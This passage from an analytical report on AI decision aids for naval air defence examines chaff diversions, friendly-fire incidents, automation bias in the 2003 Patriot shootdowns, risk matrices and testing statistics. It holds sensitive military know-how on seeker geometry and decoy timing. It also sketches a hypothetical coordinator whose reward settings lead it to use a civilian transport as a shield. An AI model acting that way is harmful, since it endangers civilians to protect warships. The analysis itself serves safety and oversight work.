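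The main disagreement is over what the chaff did. Schulte writes that it drew the missiles away from Ambuscade, and that they flew through the cloud and searched for another target. A government minister told Parliament more guardedly that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and instead found the Atlantic Conveyor, at the outer limit of the area they were searching (Hansard, 1983). If Schulte is right, chaff in another position might have sent the missiles past every ship. The minister's wording leaves open whether they ever locked on to a warship. If they didn't, the transport needed its own protection wherever the frigates put their chaff. Neither version shows that firing chaff was a mistake, since without it the missiles might have hit a carrier.

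The position of a chaff cloud can determine whether a missile finds another ship. In a hypothetical example, a missile heading due north leaves a chaff cloud, and its seeker searches 20 degrees to either side of its course. A transport is 5 kilometres north and 1.5 kilometres east of the missile, about 17 degrees off its course, so the seeker can find it. If the cloud had drawn the missile one kilometre farther west, the transport would have been about 27 degrees off its course and outside the search area.

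Chaff fired too early may no longer protect the ship, because a ship sailing away from it at 15 metres per second is 600 metres from the cloud after 40 seconds. If the crew fires too late, the missile may already have locked on to the ship.

Hard-kill weapons could have engaged the missiles that got past the chaff. According to another account on Think Defence, HMS Brilliant's weapon system tracked both missiles throughout their approach, but they were out of range. Men aboard the Atlantic Conveyor could fire at them only with small arms and machine guns, according to Schulte. In the invented example, the missile takes 17 seconds to travel from the chaff cloud to the transport. A coordinated group could have used that time to engage it if a ship with suitable weapons had already been placed near the transport.

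Five days later, chaff worked without this side effect. According to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*, an Exocet meant for the carriers headed for the frigate HMS Avenger instead, but chaff decoyed it and it fell into the sea. Schulte notes other reports that gunfire brought the missile down.

The record of these attacks could mislead a machine-learning aid. Schulte found that soft kill defeated every missile in the salvo whenever an alert defender used it. But he counts the two Exocets of 25 May twice, as two misses against Ambuscade, a defended ship, and as two hits on the Atlantic Conveyor, which he lists among ships that could have defended themselves but did not. A model trained on results for each ship separately would learn that chaff succeeded that day. If the whole group of ships counts as one defended target, the hits on defended targets from 1982 onwards rise from 9 of 20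 to 11 of 20.

### USS Jarrett fires at USS Missouri's chaff

One ship's soft-kill countermeasure can also trigger another ship's hard-kill weapon. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of warships that included the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri fired chaff. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away, and its Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a US Defense Department account, gives a former Missouri officer's estimate that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through a thin outer wall and a guest berth, and nobody was hurt.

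GulfLINK calls this a malfunction but does not identify a broken part. The gun may have been faulty, or the chaff may have matched the gun's rules for a target. A repair would fix only the first problem. If the rules were the cause, every Phalanx with the same settings could fire at a neighbouring ship's chaff.

The destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down one of the Silkworms with a Sea Dart missile. Schulte calls this the first confirmed success of a surface-to-air missile against an anti-ship missile in combat. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* adds that flares and chaff had already confused the Silkworm, which passed close behind Missouri before Gloucester hit it. If so, Gloucester's shot mattered chiefly because a missile that has missed one ship can still hit another. The Atlantic Conveyor had no ship like Gloucester within range to defend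 it.

The group in 1991 therefore had the right combination of defences, but no effective way to stop one from interfering with the other. A person would hardly have had time to step in. The Los Angeles Times' 1991 graphic *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS* shows the Phalanx engaging at one mile and firing 3,000 rounds a minute. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second crosses that mile in 1.8 seconds, in which the Phalanx can fire 90 rounds.

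Any safeguard has to be built into the software beforehand. Ships could announce each chaff launch over their data link, and an automatic gun could hold fire in the direction of a friendly ship. Missouri was about 270 metres long, so from 4 kilometres it filled at most 4 degrees of the horizon. Blocking 20 degrees to allow for the chaff would stop the gun from firing in only about 6 per cent of directions. A missile could still come from one of those directions, so the software might lift the block for a track that is clearly closing on the gun's own ship.

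A learned classifier might tell chaff from a missile by how quickly the chaff slows down, although an ordinary speed check could do much of this. If developers trained the classifier only on exercises with one ship, its training data would include no chaff from other ships.

### What a learned coordinator should aim for

Software that controls decoys for a whole group could prevent some of these failures, provided its objective covers the whole group. *A Multi-Layer Electronic and Cyber Interference Model for AI-Driven Cruise Missiles* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning coordinator for a defence on land that adjusts jamming and deception as conditions change. Its reward typically favours turning the missile farther from the real target and making it less likely to acquire that target, with a penalty for using too many resources. The chaff of 25 May 1982 would have scored highly on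 these measures. The paper lists the weather and information about the missile as inputs. An agent at sea with only those inputs could not learn to avoid diverting a missile towards a transport, because it would not know where the transport was.

Suppose a coordinator can place chaff in one of two positions to protect a frigate with a value of 4, and a transport with a value of 3 is nearby.

| Chaff position | Chance of a hit on the frigate | Chance of a hit on the transport | Expected loss to the group |
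|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4 |
| B | 15% | 5% | 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 |

An agent rewarded only for protecting the frigate would choose A, while one rewarded for protecting both ships would choose B. But if designers gave the transport a value below about 1.1, even the second agent would choose A, in effect using the transport as a shield. Crews have used this tactic deliberately. Schulte describes Syrian missile boats in 1973 that sheltered behind merchant ships and came out only to fire, and Israeli missiles hit several of the merchant ships. To keep its software from using the same tactic, a navy could set a firm limit on the risk to civilian ships, which an agent could not exceed even to protect a warship.

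*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* uses a measure closer to what a group of ships needs. Its agent coordinates several weapons to reduce damage across all the protected zones, so a drone that got past one zone and struck another would still count against the agent. The agent runs above the existing control systems, so a ship could keep conventional safeguards, such as a blocked gun sector, underneath it. The paper's results do not show how well the agent would place decoys among moving ships.

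Coordination takes time as well. If ships need five seconds to exchange data and agree on a plan, a missile at 900 metres per second comes 4.5 kilometres closer in that time. The group could save most of those seconds if, before an attack, it agreed which directions each ship covers and where each may put its chaff. The aid would then update those limits as the ships move, and each ship could act within them immediately, even if the data link failed.

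## Will the crew catch the aid's mistakes?

A person between the aid and the weapon is useful only if they stop wrong advice and let right advice through. Crews fail to stop wrong advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They fail to let right advice through because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject or delay a machine's advice even when its record is good.

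*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. The operator may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

Experience with an aid can lead a crew to trust it both too little and too much. On the invented patrol described earlier, the crew would learn to doubt "hostile" labels, because most were false alarms, and to stop checking "harmless" labels, because those were almost never wrong. Both habits make sense on patrol but are dangerous in a raid, when nearly every "hostile" label is right and far more of the "harmless" labels are given to attackers.

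### When the crew and the aid have different plans

Cruz and colleagues built their ballistic missile scenario around distrust of the aid. The defences track a missile heading for the United States, probably with a nuclear warhead, while senior leaders and AI software on the same command network each develop a response. The software adds its plan to the options, and the defenders follow either that plan or their own concept of operations.

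The study does not specify the two plans or say which is better. It warns that leaders could lose time over the conflict, or that a user who distrusts the aid could make the wrong decision. But distrusting the aid is a mistake only when the aid is right. If it has miscalculated where the missile will land, a commander who distrusts it may save a city.

How much weight a disagreement between a commander and the aid deserves depends on how often each is right. Suppose that exactly one of two plans will work, that commanders alone would pick it 80 per cent of the time and the aid 90 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent.

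| | Share of cases | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 74% | Both, in 97% of these cases |
| They disagree | 26% | The aid in 69%, the commanders in 31% |

A commander with no time to investigate should follow the aid, which will be right in about 69 per cent of disputes. If a quick investigation would find the right plan 95 per cent of the time, it is worth doing unless the delay cuts that plan's chance of working by more than about 27 per cent (0.95 × 0.73 ≈ 0.69). An intercontinental missile coasts for 20 minutes or more, which may leave time for a short check, but a fast sea-skimming missile can hit a ship 29 seconds after it comes over the horizon.

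The study's remedies, such as a required reaction time and a shared concept of operations, could shorten the argument. But commanders would still not know how often the aid has been right when it disagreed with people, which is what they most need to know. A navy could measure this in exercises by recording every disagreement and working out afterwards which side was right.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

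The best-documented cases of crews accepting wrong advice come from Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system. Its automation was conventional software.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission in the Iraq war. A Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both people aboard, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot battery to fire in self-defence, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to do so.

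Other safeguards had also failed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that a failure of the Tornado's IFF had contributed to the shootdown. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the IFF had seemed to the aircrew to be working. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the soldiers had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the soldiers had waited.

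Less than two weeks later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, studied both shootdowns for the Army. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby.

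Radar interference then produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that they should prepare, but the software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

Brookings gives a different version, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The remedy depends on which version is right. An operator who approves bad advice may need training in how to question it, but if nobody knowingly decided to fire, the operators needed a display that made clear what "ready" would do.

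Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ. Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were then in automatic mode and would fire unless a person stopped them, whereas the British findings were that the crew had to decide whether to engage. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

### Why the soldiers trusted the system

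The soldiers largely did what the Army had taught them. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes a description of the Patriot culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted mainly of drills and did not teach operators that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, although operational tests had shown this. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had weakened.

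Their trust was also based on good results. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. They also made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US batteries. A soldier could therefore watch the system handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and still have a substantial chance of being wrong to trust it on the rare occasion when it called for a shot.

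The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley is more pessimistic about what operators can do, because people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if somebody has to press a button.

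He had warned the Army about this in a 1992 working paper. The Army later added exercises based on the 2003 incidents and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. In 2017 he still thought the training was too short and that soldiers left the job before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

The reaction to the second shootdown shows the danger of too little trust. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before that approval can, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

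A more sceptical crew could have saved both aircraft shot down in 2003 and still allowed more deaths by letting one missile through. The two shootdowns killed three people. In 1991 a Scud missile killed 28 soldiers in a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software prevented an interception (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*), although most missiles that get through do not hit a full barracks.

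### Does organisation matter more than technology?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. The two systems offer a similar range of automation, but the two services prepared their crews differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Available modes | From manual identification to firing unless a person intervenes | The same range |
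| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and can do so manually even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Drills and trust in the system | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction |
| Accident examined | Crews accepted false classifications in 2003 | The crew of USS Vincennes misreported correct altitude data in 1988 |

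The comparison is good evidence that organisation matters. Army guidance and training encouraged soldiers to accept the classification on the screen, and Hawley describes the same habits from inside the Army. But the comparison does not show that organisation matters more than technology, and Kahn and colleagues claim only that organisational policies play "a significant role".

The accidents are hard to compare because the two machines performed differently. Patriot identified a friendly Tornado jet as a missile in one case and reported a missile that did not exist in the other, whereas Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. Scepticism would have given the Patriot crew a better chance of saving the Tornado, but it would not have helped the crew of Vincennes, who needed to read their displays correctly. The two systems also worked in different surroundings, and nobody has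 counted how many friendly aircraft each encountered, so the number of accidents does not show which approach is safer.

The Navy's doctrine was not more cautious in every respect. The 1991 manual also told crews that if time was short and the right IFF reply did not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so the person in charge still had to treat missing information as a threat. The Navy's emphasis on human decisions also did not prevent a problem usually associated with the Army. In December 2024, a month after the comparison appeared, USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, and investigators criticised its crew for relying too much on technology.

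Ding puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. In a waterfall process, developers write the requirements, build the system and let operators try it only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had served on warships in Vietnam, argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The developers left it out, though it might have helped the crew of Vincennes. Ding also points to identification problems in Patriot that were known from exercises and tests but remained in the system soldiers received.

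Ding argues strongly against blaming only the people at the consoles, but his evidence does not settle which cause matters most. He examines three sets of accidents and one success, an airlift-planning program used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and accidents alone cannot show how often systems built the same way worked safely. Buying software is also something organisations do, so his explanation moves much of the responsibility from the unit in the field to the procurement office and its contractors.

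A fairer test would have crews with different training use the same simulated aid, then repeat the trial with a better display. This would measure how much the training and the display each reduced wrong shots and missed threats.

### Experiments on taking advice

Surveys have tested who accepts a machine's advice, though under much gentler conditions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a decision aid. The aid was either a human or an AI, and they varied the description of its testing and competence.

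People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected people's answers. This suggests that a short introduction to an aid could be worse for a navy than a thorough one, because it may give sailors confidence before they understand the aid's limits.

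Military personnel may do this task differently from the public, although Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect this. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Each cadet identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, the cadets had better-calibrated trust in the algorithm, meaning that their trust more closely matched how much the advice deserved.

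Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public had taken the survey at least two years earlier, before many people used chatbots regularly. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful or more interested in AI. Cadets are also not experienced operators. They took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, without the pressure of an approaching missile or a captain waiting for an answer.

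A more accurate aid can make people less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew may therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes as the aid improves. Suppose an aid makes 100 errors in 10,000 recommendations and the crew catches 60, so 40 get through. If a better aid makes only 50 errors but the crew becomes complacent and catches ten, 40 still get through.

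### Do confidence scores and explanations help?

A confidence score can help a busy crew decide what to check. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, four of them wrong, and the crew has time to check ten. Checking ten at random would find 0.4 errors on average. If three of the four errors are among the ten recommendations with the lowest scores, checking those ten would find three.

The benefit disappears if the aid gives high confidence scores to its mistakes, as the radar detectors that Zang and colleagues tested often did in changed sea conditions. If all four errors had high scores, a crew that checked the ten lowest-scoring recommendations would find none of the errors and do worse than a crew that chose ten at random. A navy could guard against this by having the crew also check a few high-scoring recommendations.

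What a crew hears about an aid also affects how much they rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people used an aid differently depending on whether it was described as highly or less competent. A manufacturer's confident description could therefore increase automation bias before the first watch. Measured error rates for different kinds of contact would be more useful to a crew than a general assurance.

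*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations also made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were judging written reviews and answering law-school admission questions. These tasks are very different from air defence, but a crew with seconds to decide would probably have even less chance to find the flaw in a plausible explanation.

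Showing the crew the evidence for and against the aid's answer may work better than explaining only why the answer is right. After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress to study how crews decide and design better displays and training. One of its prototype displays listed the evidence for and against competing assessments of a contact. If an airliner were wrongly labelled as an attacker, such a display could list "climbing" and "civil IFF code" beside "heading for the ship", so an officer expecting an attack would also see the facts that did not fit.

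### Is human confirmation a real safeguard?

The case for confirmation is strongest when a person has information the software lacks. In 2003 a soldier could know that many coalition jets were returning, while the software matched a single track against its classification rules. On a ship, an officer might know that the carrier's aircraft are due back, or hear a pilot's voice on the radio. Even a pause can help, as the British inquiry thought it would have for the Tornado.

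The argument against relying on the crew is that operators often have no time to check the aid's output and nothing to add to it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, told Breaking Defense that an inattentive operator provides only "the illusion of human judgment". Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, made a similar argument in Military Times in 2026, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. The machine stopped so often with unclear error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. When it malfunctioned, they pressed the key again. The machine gave six patients overdoses, and three died.

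A crew can also do harm by intervening. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies that part better. A crew that checks an aid's advice will sometimes overrule it when it is right. The next table assumes that the crew catches half of the aid's errors, and that wrongly overruling good advice is as bad as letting an error through.

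| Aid's errors in 10,000 recommendations | Errors the crew catches | Good advice it can overrule before it does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 of 9,000 (5.6%) |
| 200 | 100 | 100 of 9,800 (1.0%) |
| 50 | 25 | 25 of 9,950 (0.25%) |

The better the aid, the harder it is for a crew to improve on it. Whether the crew's interventions help also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If firing on an airliner is 20 times as bad as delaying a justified shot, a crew that prevents 25 such shootings can delay 500 justified shots before it does more harm than good. Few navies would accept that many delays during a missile attack, but many would on a peacetime patrol.

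Crew confirmation is a weaker safeguard when time is short. Against the fastest missile in the earlier example, a crew would have to fire within two seconds of detection to leave time for a second shot. A person cannot check much in that time, so the main human decision comes earlier, when the captain chooses the automatic mode and the kinds of track it may engage.

The Army later adopted a rule of this kind for Patriot. Its manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles they may use either mode, and typically use automatic. This leaves the decision to people when they are most likely to have time to make it. But the rule depends on how the system classifies the target. In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where the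 F/A-18 was flying, so the new rule would still have allowed automatic mode for both shots.

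## How likely and how serious is each failure, and how good are the estimates?

A navy cannot fix every failure of an aid at once, so it has to estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Safety engineers often combine the two estimates in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell contains a risk rating, and engineers usually deal with the failures rated highest first.

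In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four categories of severity. "Catastrophic" starts at one death or a loss of $10 million. "Critical" starts at a permanent partial disability, three people in hospital or a loss of $1 million, and "marginal" starts at one lost working day or a loss of $100,000. Anything less is "negligible". The probabilities below are examples from an appendix to the standard.

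| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

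In the invented fault tree, the aid's mistake leads the ship to shoot down a stray airliner in 24 of every 10,000 encounters. The severity is catastrophic and the probability is occasional, so the risk is High. If better displays cut the figure to 5 in 10,000, the probability per encounter becomes remote and the risk falls to Serious. But at that rate, a ship that meets 50 such airliners during its service life has about a 2.5 per cent chance of shooting one down, which counts as probable, so the risk is High again. The standard allows a programme to state probability per missile firing, flight hour, year or lifetime, so two ratings are comparable only if they use the same unit.

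### The ratings in the Cruz study

Cruz and colleagues used a different method from this matrix, the Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the armed forces apply to the security and privacy of information systems. They assigned each failure mode one of five levels of likelihood, from low to high, and one of five levels of impact, from negligible to critical. They then used a matrix to convert each pair of levels into a rating of Low, Moderate or High. The table shows the number of each rating in their main text.

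| Scenario | Hazard | High | Moderate | Low | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile defence | Slow response | 1 | 0 | 3 | Moderate |
| | Ineffective countermeasure | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| | Wrong lethal object | 0 | 3 | 1 | |
| | Wrong place or time of impact | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Ship self-defence | Misidentification | 1 | 4 | 1 | High |
| | Ineffective response | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Area defence | Nobody engages the threat | 2 | 3 | 0 | High |
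| | The defenders do not neutralise it | 2 | 0 | 0 | |

The one High rating under misidentification is for meaningless patterns in the training data. The ratings for the wrong lethal object are mostly Moderate, but they are not very reassuring because the fault tree leaves out decoys mistaken for the warhead.

The students called the risks "unquantifiable" because the aids were hypothetical. They relied on their experience of risk analysis and their tactical knowledge, and recommended quantifying the risks once real aids exist. This was a reasonable way to start, but they did not define their likelihood levels, so a reader cannot tell whether "medium high" means one engagement in three or one in three hundred.

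They also rated the likelihood of each failure, whereas the Department of Defense rates the likelihood of the mishap. In the invented tree, the aid mislabels one airliner in 100, but the crew stops about three-quarters of those mistakes from becoming shootdowns. Two equally likely failures can therefore carry very different risks.

### Conflicting ratings

Some ratings contradict others in the same study.

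| Subject | In one place | In another |
|---|---|---|
| The aid mishandles a misfire | High | Moderate |
| The aid's recommendation is late (ballistic missile scenario) | Low | High |
| Two aids disagree | Low probability | Medium-high probability |
| The crew's plan conflicts with the aid's | Medium-high likelihood, critical impact | Medium likelihood, minor impact |

The conflicts over the misfire and the late recommendation look like clerical slips, because the stated likelihood and impact fit only one of the two ratings. The conflicts over disagreement are more serious, because disagreement is the main subject of two of the three scenarios. The study's final chart also mistakenly shows severities of 2, 3 and 4 for distrust, poor training data and bias, although the text gives all three a 4. The students seem to have swapped the axes.

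More seriously, the likelihoods do not all measure the same thing, because some assume that a safeguard works. The study gives an outdated concept of operations a low likelihood because the Department of Defense requires annual updates, but it gives a similar failure under another hazard a medium-high likelihood because people do not always follow the rules on updates. It also rates the impact of user error as only minor "because the AI will be making the recommendations", which assumes that the aid is right.

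Other likelihood ratings assume that the failure has already happened. The students rated the chance that the ship's aid recommends an ineffective engagement as high because the aid lacked the correct data in the scenario they wrote. The rating therefore doesn't estimate how often a ship would face that scenario, which is what a navy needs to know.

Small differences in judgement can also change a rating. A wrong impact calculation has a critical impact under both "wrong lethal object" and "wrong place or time", but its likelihood is medium-low under the first and medium under the second. That difference raises its rating from Moderate to High.

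### Why an average can hide a disaster

Cruz and colleagues say they averaged the ratings to get each scenario's overall risk, but that would make ship self-defence Moderate, and they call it High. If Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, the averages are 2.1 for ballistic missile defence, 2.2 for ship self-defence and 2.6 for area defence. Multiplying each likelihood by its impact, both on scales of 1 to 5, also suggests a Moderate rating for ship self-defence, because the average is 12.3 and their matrix rates failures that score 12 as Moderate.

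High may still be the better description, because averaging is the wrong way to combine these risks. Each new branch at an OR gate in a fault tree can only add to the danger, but a branch with a low rating brings the average down. Removing the four Low entries from the ballistic missile scenario would raise its average from 2.1 to 2.5, although the defences would be no more dangerous.

Suppose one failure lets a missile through in 10 per cent of attacks, and nine others each do so in 0.01 per cent. The average across the ten failures is about 1 per cent, but the chance that a missile gets through in a given attack is about 10 per cent. A navy that looked only at the average could miss the failure that causes nearly all the risk.

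### Critics and defenders of risk matrices

Some problems with risk matrices would remain even with better data. In the best-known critique, "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", Tony Cox argues that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards and sometimes gives the smaller risk the higher rating (summarised by risk practitioner Talbot, 2018).

The official US matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a ship worth $2 billion has a 0.09 per cent chance of sinking because of one fault, and a 2 per cent chance of $2 million in damage from another. The matrix rates the damage High and the sinking Serious, which is one level lower. Yet the expected loss from the sinking is $1.8 million, 45 times the $40,000 expected from the damage. Cox warns that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random when severe events are rare and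 mild ones common, which is a fair description of ship air defence.

The top category, "catastrophic", also covers a huge range of losses, including both an accidental launch that destroys only a $39 million SM-3 interceptor and the shooting down of an airliner with 290 people aboard.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing risk matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. In the airliner example, an analyst might put the aid's error rate between 0.3 and 3 per cent, the chance that the crew confirms the error between 10 and 60 per cent, and the chance that nobody aborts the shot between 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1.8 shootdowns in 10,000 encounters, and multiplying the highest gives 162. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, but the range shows how uncertain the analyst is, which a single rating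 of "High" would hide.

Talbot replies that Cox's article uses poorly defined scales. Clearer definitions would help with a study like that of Cruz and colleagues, but the sinking example uses well-defined scales and still puts the risks in the wrong order because each cell covers such a wide range.

A stronger defence is that a matrix is a quick way to order work when nobody has good numbers. Cruz and colleagues use theirs to show developers which failures to deal with first. A matrix also gives different programmes a common vocabulary. Hales reports that when a Pentagon working group looked for a civilian standard to replace 882E, it required a compatible matrix, and that the only serious candidate's lack of a mandatory one counted against it. 882E was kept, but DeLuca (2024) reports that experts reviewing it for the working group identified 62 gaps.

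The ratings in the Cruz study are of limited use even for deciding what to fix first. Fifteen of the 42 entries in its summary tables are rated High, and the ratings don't help a developer with money to fix only three of those choose among them.

### Rating software by how much it controls

For software, the Department of Defense's standard considers how much control the software has rather than relying on severity and probability alone, because past records rarely show how often a particular function will fail. If a mistake could kill someone and the software acts without any chance of safe intervention, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. The same applies if an operator must act immediately on what the software displays to prevent a mishap. If a person must complete the command and there are several independent safeguards, the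 programme can skip the code analysis. For the most critical software, the programme must either pay for all the required work or record the risk as High.

This suits a decision aid better than a guessed probability because it accounts for the ship's operating mode. An aid may only give advice during a quiet patrol but control the outcome in an automatic mode, so developers should prepare it for the more demanding role. But analysing the code reveals little about a trained model, so testing has to provide most of the evidence.

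### What testing can prove

Suppose an aid makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction *p* of engagements. The chance that it completes *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without an error, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. The next table shows how many trials they need for stricter claims.

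| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

At 20 live trials a week, 30,000 trials would take about 29 years. An aid that fails once in 100,000 engagements, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in those trials.

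A computer that simulates one engagement every ten seconds can run the required 30,000 trials in three and a half days, but the result applies only to engagements like those in the simulation.

### Why 30,000 clean simulations prove less than they seem to

The formula assumes the trials are independent. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times with slightly different noise. If the aid either succeeds on all 100 versions of a scenario or fails on all 100, the 30,000 runs count as only 300 independent trials. The upper limit on the error rate is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

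Real attacks may also differ from simulated ones. Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that nobody can ensure that simulated data resemble what a system will encounter in a future conflict. Suppose 1 per cent of real attacks use a tactic missing from the simulation, and the aid fails in half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, 50 times the limit testers thought they had established.

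A good overall result can also hide a bad result on rare cases. If just 30 of the 30,000 trials include an airliner off its usual route, a run with no failures shows only that the aid fails on fewer than about one in ten of those airliners. Kroll and Berzins recommend measuring errors separately for each group that matters. They add that choosing the groups takes expert knowledge, because no algorithm can find the right ones from the data alone.

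Combining groups can reverse a comparison, an effect called Simpson's paradox. In this invented example, the new aid is better against both kinds of threat but looks much worse overall, because testers tested it mostly against missiles.

| | Errors on drones | Errors on missiles | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old aid | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| New aid | 1 of 100 (1%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 136 of 1,000 (13.6%) |

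The enemy can also make a test result out of date by changing weapons or tactics. Berzins recommends research into risk analysis based on game theory, which would account for how the attacker reacts to the defence. His project's overall conclusion in 2021 was that methods for assessing the safety of systems with AI parts were "not sufficient for Navy needs".

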